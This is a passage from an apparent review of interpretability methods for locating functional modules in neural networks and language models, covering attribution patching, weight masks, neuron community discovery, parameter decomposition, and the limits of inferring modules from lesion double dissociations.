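Here *a* is the neuron's activity on "The key" and *a*′ is its activity on "The keys". The task metric *m* is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", and the gradient ∂*m*/∂*a* is how fast *m* changes with small changes in the neuron's activity. Running the model on both inputs gives every neuron's activity, and one backward pass, a calculation also used in training, gives every gradient. The experimenter averages each neuron's scores over many pairs and ranks the neurons. The experimenter should then ablate the top-ranked neurons to check the estimate, as Han and colleagues did when they applied the method across 46 tasks.

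For example, suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on "The key" and 1 on "The keys", and the gradient at 3 is 0.4. The score is (1 − 3) × 0.4 = −0.8, so the swap should lower the model's preference for "is" by 0.8.

This estimate would be exact if *m* changed along a straight line between the two activities. Suppose instead that the neuron affects *m* only through a later unit, which computes max(0, *a* − 2) and adds 0.4 times its output to *m*. That unit contributes 0.4 at *a* = 3 and nothing at *a* = 1. The swap lowers *m* by only 0.4, half the estimate, because *m* stops falling once *a* reaches 2. Starting from "The keys" gives a worse result. The gradient at *a* = 1 is 0, so the neuron scores 0 and drops out of the ranking, although raising its activity to 3 would increase *m* by 0.4.

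Both kinds of error occur in real models. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared the estimated and measured effects of connections between a model's components. On average, the measured effects were about half as large as the estimates, and the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects.

Attention heads often cause the opposite error. A head gives each earlier token a matching score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. When a weight is already close to 0 or 1, a small change in the score hardly moves it, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would matter. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the score must rise by roughly log(1/α) to make a small weight α large, which is about 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024)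 found that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys, the vectors that a head compares to produce its scores. They recovered many of these by calculating the actual change in the attention weights and using the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the network.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a more general account of the error. With δ = *a*′ − *a*, the largest part of it for a single neuron is usually

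½ *m*″ δ²,

where *m*″ is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Suppose the curve in the example bends smoothly, with *m*″ = 0.2, instead of having a sharp corner. The correction is then ½ × 0.2 × 4 = 0.4, and adding it to −0.8 gives the true effect of −0.4. Most of the bending comes from the layers after the neuron. The curvature that Zhang and Wang measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own response, with almost no correlation between the two. Corrections that consider only the neuron therefore do not work.

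Zhang and Wang also measured the error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects. The error was between 15% and 22% in five models on the names task, and between 42% and 69% on recalling facts. In GPT-2 small, one attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so an experimenter who took the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it.

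To catch such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original score. In the smooth version of the example, this gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. They treat any ratio above 0.3 as suspect, and the missed head's ratio was 1.32. In a test on Pythia-410M, a small open model, this threshold caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, though only 36% of the estimates it flagged were badly wrong. Applying the correction moved the missed head up to 12th place, but on the factual tasks it generally reduced the error by only a few percentage points.

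Another remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between *a* and *a*′. In the sharp-cornered example, the gradient is 0.4 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −2 × 0.2 = −0.4, which is correct. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained better rankings with RelP, a method that needs less computation and treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers during the backward pass. They ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences that tested whether the verb agreed with its subject, then checked the result on 40 new pairs in the unmodified model. When they kept about 200 neurons and set the other MLP neurons to their averages, the model's preference for the right verb barely changed. When they ablated those 200 instead,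 the preference almost disappeared. So the approximation can work well, at least for a simple point of grammar with closely matched pairs.

Even with a better gradient, attribution patching misses neurons that are equally active in both versions of a pair. Suppose one neuron signals that a verb should come next, and is equally active after "key" and "keys". The model may need it to produce either verb, but *a*′ − *a* is 0, so the score is also 0. Attribution patching with these pairs therefore ranks neurons by how much they help to tell singular from plural, which is only one part of grammar. When no pairs are available, Arora and colleagues replace the alternative activity with 0 and multiply *a* itself by the gradient. This includes neurons that stay the same between versions, but it estimates the effect of zero ablation and shares its drawbacks.

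### Learned weight masks

Csordás and colleagues developed learned weight masks in 2020, before most of this work on large language models. The method is now mainly of historical interest because it needs one extra trainable number for every weight in the network and a new round of training for every ability. It is still useful as a comparison because it searches directly for a set of weights that can perform the task, instead of scoring each part separately.

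Each frozen weight of the trained network has a score *l*, and the mask keeps that weight with probability σ(*l*), where σ(*l*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). At the start this probability is 0.9. At each step the procedure draws two random numbers *U*₁ and *U*₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

*s* = σ((*l* − log(log *U*₁ / log *U*₂)) / τ),

where τ controls how sharply *s* switches between 0 and 1. It keeps the weight if *s* is above 0.5 and deletes it otherwise. The network then attempts the target task, such as addition alone. Rounding *s* to 0 or 1 would normally block the gradient, so the backward pass skips the rounding. A penalty proportional to *l* pushes every score down. A weight that does nothing for addition has no opposing push, and its score falls until the mask deletes it. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is still above one half.

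Csordás and colleagues restricted the mask to values of 0 and 1, because values in between would rescale the weights and could give the network a new function. Deletion alone might still do this to some extent, because a search over many weights could assemble a working adder from pieces that the intact network never uses together. Training a mask on a network with random weights would show how much the search can achieve when the network has learned nothing.

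The experiments tested two properties. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses if it applies the same weights wherever the same function is needed. In the experiment on specialising, described earlier, the weights for addition and multiplication were partly separate, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When Csordás and colleagues ran a feed-forward network with only its addition weights and asked for a product, it tended to add. An LSTM given the same test tended to give invalid answers, so its weights for the two operations were probably less separate.

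In the reuse experiment, where each pair of numbers had its own inputs and outputs, the networks learned addition separately for each pair. This may have been because a network cannot use one adder for two pairs at the same time. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM that received one pair after the other. It still learned addition twice. Deleting the first pair's weights left its accuracy at 4% on the first pair and 96% on the second, and deleting the second pair's weights left it at 99% and 3%.

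Sharing thus depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on what it did with them. The researchers suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights must both carry the numbers to a common adder and add them.

Similar patterns appeared in larger tasks. Networks that translated simple commands into actions used some weights only for certain combinations of commands, although the same rules applied to the other combinations. In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found weights whose removal sharply lowered accuracy on one class of object.

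The method has two further limits. Deleting all the weights in a mask can separate two functions only if they share no weights, because any shared weights are deleted too. And if a network contains two complete adders for the same inputs, the penalty is lower if the mask keeps only one, so the mask can omit weights that the intact network uses.

### Responding to an ability and causing it

The four neurons in the next table belong to an invented network that can add. The localizer compares sums with ordinary sentences, attribution patching uses pairs such as "7 + 5" and "7 + 6", and the mask is trained on sums.

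| Neuron | Localizer | Attribution patching | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two numbers | High | High | Kept |
| Responds to sums, but no later unit uses it | High | Zero | Deleted |
| Has the same activity on every input, but sums fail without it | Zero | Zero | Kept |
| Carries the plus sign to the neurons that add | High | Zero | Kept |

A neuron whose output no later unit uses can respond to addition without helping to cause it. Only the localizer selects such a neuron, because a high *t* depends on what drives a unit, not on where its output goes. Lesioning is therefore needed to test whether the units a localizer selects cause the ability. The localizer's selections were good in the experiments on language, but often no better than random in those on mathematics and theory of mind.

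Attribution patching and masks both depend on the answer, so they avoid this mistake, but they can make others. The network needs the neuron with constant activity in order to add correctly, yet attribution patching gives that neuron a score of zero because its activity does not differ within a pair. The neuron that carries the plus sign also scores zero with these pairs. If the experimenter uses "7 + 5" and "7 − 5" instead, it scores high and its row becomes identical to that of the neuron that adds. A lesion would not distinguish these two neurons either, because addition needs both. The experimenter would have to find out what each one computes, for example by checking whether its activity changes with the two numbers or only with the sign.

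## How can modules be found without naming the ability first?

Localizers, attribution patching and weight masks can find parts only for abilities that an experimenter has thought to test, and the experimenter's categories may not match how the network is organized. Researchers can avoid imposing these categories by first sorting the network's parts into groups, based on its wiring or its behaviour on ordinary text, and then working out what each group does. But like a localizer, a grouping method will nearly always return something, whether or not the network has real modules, and not every study has checked the effect of removing the groups.

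### Clustering the weights

The oldest of these methods is the one in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which groups neurons by their wiring alone. It takes the strength of a connection to be the absolute value of its weight, and scores a division of the network into groups *X*₁ to *X*ₖ by the normalised cut,

n-cut = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ),

where *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections between a group and the rest of the network, and vol(*X*ᵢ) is the total strength attached to the group's neurons. A connection inside the group counts twice in vol(*X*ᵢ), once from each end. If a group's internal connections add up to 8 and its outside connections to 4, its term is 4 / (2 × 8 + 4) = 0.2, which means that a fifth of its connection strength leads out of the group. Low scores indicate clean divisions. Checking every possible division would take far too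 long, so the researchers used an approximate method called spectral clustering.

The researchers divided small image classifiers, each with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, into four groups of neurons. Ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had an average n-cut of 1.88, so about 47% of a typical group's connection strength led out of it. A low score could result from pruning, because any network with few connections left is easier to divide. They therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their number and sizes but destroys their arrangement. The shuffled copies averaged 1.99, or about 50%. All ten clothing networks scored lower than all their 320 shuffled copies, so the difference is reliable, but it is only three percentage points. Seven of ten networks trained on handwritten digits also passed this test. Only one of ten networks trained on small photographs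 of animals and vehicles passed, and five divided less cleanly than all their shuffled copies.

Another experiment in the same paper makes it doubtful that such groups correspond to separate functions. The researchers trained ten networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising. Their average n-cut was also 1.88, and all ten were more clustered than their shuffled copies. Networks given too many random images to memorise were, on average, no more clustered than their shuffled copies. Clustering therefore seems to accompany learning of any kind, even memorisation, which involves no obvious set of separate abilities.

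The researchers divided one network trained to recognise clothing into ten clusters. They disabled each cluster's neurons in a single layer and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from disabling 100 random sets of the same size in that layer. Disabling some of the clusters' neurons reduced accuracy clearly more than disabling random ones, though many of these groups were tiny or reduced it by less than one percentage point. However, the researchers measured only accuracy over all ten kinds of clothing, so a loss of five points might mean that the network could no longer recognise shoes, or that it had become slightly worse at everything.

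They also disabled pairs of important pieces in different layers. If disabling the earlier piece makes no further difference once the later one is disabled, all of the earlier piece's information probably passed through the later one. This roughly showed which pieces depend on which, but not what any of them does. Researchers can also train a network so that its weights form clusters, but apart from pruning, nothing in the training of these networks encouraged clustering.

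### Grouping neurons that a model uses together

A graph of weights doesn't show which neurons are active. A strong connection from a neuron that is almost never active has little effect on what the network does, and two neurons with no direct connection may contribute to the same prediction. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead built a graph linking neurons that Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly used on the same inputs.

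They began by finding the most influential neurons on each of ten million prompts, mostly passages from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. The score for one MLP neuron is

|*h* × ∂log *p* / ∂*h*|,

where *h* is the neuron's activity at the last token of the prompt and *p* is the probability of the model's preferred next token. This estimates the effect of zero ablation, as in Arora and colleagues' method for inputs without matched pairs. Shilov and colleagues kept the top five neurons in each layer. As a check, they compared the scores for one layer with lists of neurons that earlier researchers had linked to arithmetic. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons listed for adding numbers and 14 of the 15 for counting forward through the days of the week.

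Shilov and colleagues then counted how many prompts each pair of neurons shared. The raw count is misleading because two neurons that are often influential will share many prompts by chance. The strength of their link is therefore a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose two neurons each make the top five on 100,000 of the ten million prompts. They would share about 1,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32, so 1,100 shared prompts give a z-score of only about 3. If two rarer neurons each make the top five on 1,000 prompts, they would share 0.1 prompts by chance, so 50 shared prompts give a z-score of nearly 160. The researchers kept links with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five shared prompts.

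To divide this graph into communities they used the Leiden algorithm, a standard search procedure, which looked for the division with the highest value of

Σ [*w* − γ*n*(*n* − 1)/2].

The sum runs over communities, where *w* is the total z-score of the links inside a community and *n* is its number of neurons. Each pair of neurons in the same community lowers the sum by γ, whether or not a link joins them. The two rare neurons in the example could form a community by themselves at γ = 128, because the z-score of their link is greater than 128, but they would separate at γ = 256. No single value suits every mechanism, so Shilov and colleagues ran the search at six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were influential on more than a fifth of prompts, and discarded communities with more than 128 neurons.

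All this only produces candidates. The last step tested them by ablation on about ten million new prompts. The tests compare the model's predictions with and without the ablation by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)),

where *p*(*t*) is the intact model's probability for a possible next token *t* and *q*(*t*) is the altered model's. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical. If the intact model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the altered model gives that token a probability of about 82%, and 0.7 means about 50%. For a chosen set of the community's layers, all three conditions in the table have to hold on the same prompt.

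| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in those layers | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

Checking layer necessity guards against a trivial finding of sufficiency. If the model can do without all of a layer's MLP neurons, any handful of them will look sufficient.

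Sufficiency has a narrower meaning here than usual. The attention heads and all the other layers run normally, and the ablation applies only at the last token, so a community that passes the test accounts only for what certain layers contribute to a prediction. The tests also use zero ablation, which risks spoofing. Leaving the always-on neurons intact probably reduces that risk, since later layers are likely to rely on them for almost every input.

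### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community consists mainly of neurons that, after the article "an", promote words beginning with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues examined six of these neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an". Those six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, four of which are always on.

When the researchers removed the six neurons, the median divergence was 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's preferred next word changed from "essential" to "crucial". When they kept only the six and the four always-on neurons in those layers, the median divergence was just 0.053. Removing six random neurons made almost no difference, though this is a weak control. Removing the original six did not affect some prompts, including stock phrases such as "to give you an", where the rest of the model can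 presumably predict "example" from the phrase itself.

Removing all the MLP neurons in the six layers except the four always-on ones gave a median divergence of 3.15, less than the 4.99 from removing only the six neurons. The other neurons must therefore push the prediction in the wrong direction when the six are missing, perhaps towards ordinary words that start with a consonant. The 4.99 includes that push, so it overstates what the six neurons contribute by themselves.

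The six neurons help select the word "essential" by adding the constraint that the word must begin with a vowel. They seem to perform this small function on their own, while other parts of the model supply the meaning of the sentence.

Shilov and colleagues also tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests. For these trials, they removed all other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones.

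| Neurons kept from the community | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest by itself, yet removing it from the full set changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and several different combinations of them are enough to produce it. An experimenter who ablated one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered. Other communities are less redundant. In a community of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

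The evidence is weaker on selectivity, which the definition of a functional module also requires. The full "an" community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in "an", but this count includes only prompts where the community was both necessary and sufficient. Removing the community could also spoil predictions after "the". If those predictions also needed many other neurons in the same layers, the community would not be sufficient for them, and the prompts would not be counted. To show that the damage is selective, the researchers would have to remove the community and measure the effect on a broad sample of other text.

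### How much of the model the communities explain

The search found thousands of communities. The table lists some others, with the number of neurons tested and an example of what changed when Shilov and colleagues removed those neurons.

| Apparent function | Neurons | Example | Prediction before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | "are" → "is" |
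| Copy a name from earlier text | 7 | A warning about malware posing as "Delta.exe" | "Delta" → "location" |
| Add | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | "three" → "four" |
| Multiply or divide | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | "47" → "43" |
| Hold back the word "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | "fractions" at 21% → 74% |

The multiplication community also helped the model convert kilometres into miles. An experimenter listing abilities might well have listed factorising numbers and converting units separately. The method is meant to reveal when such abilities share a community.

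Most communities do something much narrower than arithmetic. Shilov and colleagues had another language model label 5,281 of them. It classed 42% as completing common phrases such as "make up" and about 20% as holding back a particular word. It put only 3.7% in the retrieval or computation class, which includes arithmetic and copying. Under 3% of the communities handled grammar, but these accounted for 15% of the prompts that the labelled communities explained, because a rule such as the one for "an" applies very often. The researchers warn that these labels may be wrong or too broad.

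At least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer on only 10.3% of the new prompts. A single community passed in four or more layers on 8.7% of prompts, and in twelve or more on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons passed in at least one layer on 6.7%.

Some of the successes are due to chance, because thousands of communities could pass on each prompt, in many different combinations of layers. To estimate this effect, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and layers the same. In a smaller run based on one million prompts, the real communities explained 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. Some shuffled communities probably pass because they include a neuron that can account for a layer by itself. The large gap still shows that the real groupings contain information about which neurons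 work together.

The unexplained prompts do not show that the rest of the model lacks small modules, because the search can miss a community if the text contains too few relevant examples, the gradient misjudges its neurons, or the algorithm splits it. At each value of γ, a neuron can belong to only one community, although it may take part in several mechanisms. The method examines only the last token, so it misses any mechanism that works across several tokens. For example, in "2 + 5 =", some neurons may read the numbers when they first appear, and others may add them at the end. Researchers also disagree about whether single neurons are the right units to group.

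### Groups defined by activity or by skill

One common approach is to group neurons by how active they are. Shilov and colleagues tested this in their comparison of scoring methods by ranking neurons by activity alone, without the gradient. The resulting communities explained only 2.5–2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities did, so activity alone was a poor guide to which neurons would pass the causal tests.

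Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, rely on activity throughout. They gave three Qwen2.5 models thousands of requests in seven categories, including coding, mathematics, translation and ethics, and recorded how active each MLP neuron was on each request compared with its own average. They then sorted the neurons and the requests together into the same number of groups, so that each group of neurons had a matching group of requests. The algorithm, which did not see the categories, moved one neuron or request at a time to increase

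*L* = ξ × *B*,

where ξ is the average activity of the neurons on their matching requests. *B* is high when the groups are similar in size, and without it the algorithm might produce one huge group and many tiny ones.

The groups line up well with human categories. The researchers used another language model to suggest a label for each group, based on the requests that most activated it. The labels included algorithmic programming, creative writing and role-playing. With 15 groups in the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier given only each group's average activity identified the category of new requests 82% of the time, compared with 79% for groups from a standard clustering method and about 14% for guessing. When the researchers allowed more groups, a large programming group split into smaller ones, including one for debugging.

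Yu and colleagues call the groups decoupled, but this is partly a result of their procedure. It assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so the groups cannot overlap, and it maximises each group's activity on the matching requests, so each group will tend to respond most to those. They report no ablation, so their results show which neurons are active on which kinds of request, but not whether the model needs the "programming" neurons to write programs.

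An ablation would be hard to interpret because the groups are so large. With ten groups in the largest model, each has roughly 50,000 neurons, compared with six in the "an" community. Removing a tenth of a model's MLP neurons would probably harm most of what it does. A table of how removing each group affects each of the seven categories would still show whether the damage was selective.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used even larger "modules", which are whole weight matrices with millions of weights each, seven to a layer. They began with a list of skills drawn from cognitive science, so only the grouping was free of human categories. ChatGPT labelled the skills needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. The researchers then pruned three models from the Llama family separately for each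 dataset and recorded what fraction of each matrix survived. They combined the two sets of results to link every skill to every matrix, and a clustering algorithm grouped matrices linked to similar skills.

Different communities of matrices had different mixtures of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues clustered the skills according to which matrices the skills had in common, the clusters matched psychologists' categories, such as memory and language, only about as well as random clusters would.

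They intervened on the communities of matrices by retraining rather than removing them. They fine-tuned one community on datasets that called for its skills and compared the result with fine-tuning an equal number of randomly chosen matrices. The community's weights changed more, but accuracy was not clearly higher, and fine-tuning the whole model worked best. This counts against the idea that the communities are the best place to improve a skill. It is weaker evidence about where the existing skill resides, because a model may be able to learn a task in many places while still depending on one of them. Settling where it resides would require ablation.

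### Splitting the weights

All these methods group existing units, either neurons or matrices. But two functions may share units, and even individual weights, in which case a learned mask cannot separate them. Parameter decomposition is meant to separate them by dividing a weight between functions.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, another study led from Goodfire, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

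*W* ≈ Σ *u v*ᵀ.

Each subcomponent has two vectors. It measures how far the incoming activity *x* points along *v* and adds that amount of *u* to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. A small invented example, with a semicolon between rows, shows why this can help:

(2 0; 0 2) = (1 1; 1 1) + (1 −1; −1 1).

Suppose the layer receives only multiples of (1, 1) in one kind of text and only multiples of (1, −1) in another. For the input (3, 3), the first matrix on the right gives the whole output, (6, 6), and the second gives zero. For (3, −3), the first gives zero and the second gives the whole output, (6, −6). The two matrices are therefore separate mechanisms, although they occupy the same four positions. Deleting either of the 2s in the original matrix would damage both mechanisms.

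Many such sums are possible, so the method has to find one in which each input needs few subcomponents. A second network learns to predict an importance *g* for every subcomponent at every token, from 0 if the model can do without it to 1 if the model needs all of it. During training, the method partly or wholly ablates the unimportant subcomponents by multiplying each subcomponent by a number between *g* and 1, and it penalises any change in the model's output. Further penalties lower the importances and discourage subcomponents that are needed on too many inputs, since these may combine several unrelated jobs.

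The output must stay the same when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is removed, not just when all of them are. If one subcomponent adds 1 to a word's score and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, so removing them only together would make both look unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the score. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the procedure tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

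Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and on average 205 of them, or 2%, were important at any one token. In the attention layers, subcomponents often spanned several heads, so a search that treated each head as a unit would have split them. In a small demonstration, the researchers edited the weights involved in predicting emoticons and changed the model's behaviour as they intended.

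The decomposition is only approximate. When the researchers kept just the subcomponents with an importance above 0, the model's perplexity rose from about 15 to about 19, roughly the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The errors were larger when they searched for the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to ablate. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, compared with 67 when they removed all the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not be desirable, but some subcomponents that the method marks as unimportant clearly do matter when ablated in certain combinations.

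A subcomponent is also much smaller than most abilities. Each belongs to a single matrix, and the network uses about 200 of these subcomponents to predict one token, so a module for an ability such as addition would probably have to be a group of subcomponents from several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues provide a way to cluster subcomponents into larger components but seldom used it, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents one at a time.

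## Does selective damage prove that a module exists?

Researchers usually test a candidate module by removing it, regardless of how they found it. They most hope for a double dissociation, as in the invented network where removing group A ruined addition but spared translation, while removing group B did the reverse. Hans-Lukas Teuber, the psychologist who introduced the term in 1955, thought this pattern was needed for "conclusive proof" that a brain area has a specific function.

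Davies (2010) explains the reasoning behind Teuber's claim in *Double Dissociation*. Once the reverse lesion has shown that neither task is simply more fragile, A must do something that addition needs but translation does not, and B must do something that translation needs but addition does not.

Karl Lashley's experiments on rats show why the lesion to B is needed. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, but destroying as much as half did not affect its ability to run a simpler one. An experimenter who had damaged only one area might have wrongly concluded that this area was specialized for complex mazes.

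This reasoning can fail, and even when it holds, it shows only that the two groups contribute differently to the two tasks, not that A does the adding.

### How one shared resource can look like two modules

Suppose the network has no separate groups, and addition and translation both rely on the same 100 interchangeable units. Half the addition questions need only a few working units to be answered correctly, but most of the others need nearly all 100. Most translation questions need about 75. Accuracy on each task then depends only on how many units the experimenter removes.

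| Units removed | Addition | Translation | Addition minus translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | −30 |
| 25 | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| 40 | 50% | 20% | +30 |

A difference in lesion size alone can make a network appear to have two modules. An experimenter might remove 10 units in one place and 40 in another, and find that addition is 30 points worse than translation after one lesion and 30 points better after the other.

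Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes how to recognise this error, which neuropsychologists call a resource artefact. In the table, the heavier lesion gives the lower score on both tasks. In the original example, removing A harmed addition more and removing B harmed translation more. A single shared resource cannot produce that pattern if extra working units never lower a score, because the network with more units left must do at least as well on both tasks. This condition can fail in language models, where removing a part sometimes improves a prediction.

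Matching the lesions for severity avoids this error. If both lesions remove 10 units, both leave addition at 60% and translation at 90%, so there is no reason to infer two modules. In a real network the units are not interchangeable, so the experimenter has to adjust the size of each lesion until both do the same overall damage, measured for example by the increase in perplexity on ordinary text.

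An even better test is to make lesions of several sizes in each place and plot accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other. If the points from both places lie on one curve, the places may differ only in how much damage a lesion there does, but if the points lie on two clearly separate curves, the amount of damage alone cannot explain the difference.

Accuracy also needs to be compared with chance. If the addition problems were two-choice questions, guessing would give 50%, so the heavy lesion that seems to preserve half of the network's ability to add would have eliminated it.

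### Double dissociations in networks without separate modules

Even after matching for severity, a network can produce a genuine double dissociation without having a module for either function. The best-known example involves concrete words, such as "tart", and abstract words, such as "tact". One patient with brain damage read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones, while another read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Teuber's reasoning implies that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

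Plaut and Shallice extended Hinton and Shallice's reading network so that it converted spelling into meaning and meaning into pronunciation. They taught it 20 concrete and 20 abstract words. Concrete words averaged 18.2 features of meaning and abstract words 4.7, since an abstract word tends to mean less outside a particular context. Both kinds of word used a direct pathway from spelling to meaning and a loop through ten "clean-up" units that corrected errors in the resulting pattern.

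Plaut and Shallice then removed random connections, repeating each lesion 50 times. Two of their results show a double dissociation.

| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of those leaving the spelling units | 44% | 21% |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

The two lesions are similarly severe, with overall accuracy of about 33% and 36%. Each also does more harm than the other to one kind of word, so a difference in overall severity can't explain the pattern.

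Plaut and Shallice explain the result by the number of features each word has. Concrete words have enough features to drive the clean-up units strongly, so the loop can repair much of the damage to the direct pathway. Abstract words drive the loop weakly and rely more on the direct pathway. Recordings from the intact network partly supported this explanation. Concrete words pushed most clean-up units close to fully on or fully off, whereas abstract words left them near the middle of their range. But Plaut and Shallice had also expected abstract words to have better-organised patterns than concrete words before the loop acted on them, and they found the opposite.

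Teuber's reasoning is right that the loop contributes more to reading concrete words than abstract ones. But the loop is not a module for concrete words, because it corrects patterns of meaning for any word. The dissociation also depended on the size of the lesion. Mild and moderate damage to the loop affected both kinds of word about equally, and the advantage for abstract words appeared only when at least half of the connections in one direction were gone.

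Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined the same network in more detail and found that lesions of the same size had very different effects depending on which connections they happened to remove. Damage to either pathway could sometimes produce either deficit. A neuropsychologist who studied one unusual patient might therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which pathway served which words.

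Bullinaria replies that the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about the word "module". The two pathways are distinct parts that contribute in different degrees to the two kinds of word, so the dissociation does reveal something about how the network is organised. This is a fair point, but the difference still matters to anyone looking for functional modules. For example, deleting the loop would not cleanly remove the network's knowledge of concrete words.

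Bullinaria and Nick Chater had argued in 1995 that a large enough network without modules should produce only single dissociations. In a very small network, one unit can supply so much of an output that it acts as a module. Bullinaria measured this by dividing each hidden unit's contribution to an output unit by the total contribution that output unit received. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total because others offset them, so losing one could reverse the answer. Very few contributions were that large in a network with 100 hidden units. Bullinaria concluded that avoiding this problem can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

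However, Bullinaria also reports a strong double dissociation after damage throughout a large enough network. The network learned some items that followed a rule and others that broke it. Regular items and frequent items both resist damage better, so frequent exceptions can resist damage about as well as rare regular items, and which of them suffers more can depend on the kind of damage. Removing hidden units and removing connections affected the two sets at different relative rates. A dissociation between "rules" and "exceptions" could therefore come from how often each item appeared in training and how the experimenter damaged the network.

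Random variation between lesions can also produce a double dissociation, even if the tasks and pathways don't differ. Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network were just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose an experimenter makes 1,000 random lesions and the difference between two task scores varies around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The most extreme lesion in each direction will probably favour one task by about 16 points. If the experimenter reported only those two lesions, they would look like a convincing double dissociation. Some of the variation may be error in the scores, which retesting on new questions would reveal. The rest may be real, in which case only the full set of random lesions would show that the two reported lesions are the extremes of ordinary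 variation.

### Transistors that seem to serve one video game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a system that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked which games still worked. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games.

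Removing one transistor from the chip stops only Donkey Kong, and removing another stops only Space Invaders, which is a perfect double dissociation. Each lesion removes a single transistor and each game either runs or fails, so neither lesion size nor an arbitrary threshold can explain the pattern. But neither transistor is specialised for its game in any useful sense. The transistors belong to circuits for general operations such as adding binary numbers, and a game can still run without one if its program does not need it. Jonas and Kording expected that the apparent specialisation would not carry over to other games.

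A microprocessor is only partly comparable to a trained neural network. It is designed to run any program, and Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in their software, not in the chip. Training changes a network's weights, so it could create parts that serve only one ability. The experiment shows that inferring a module from selective damage can fail even when the data look ideal, but it doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

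### How defenders of the inference reply

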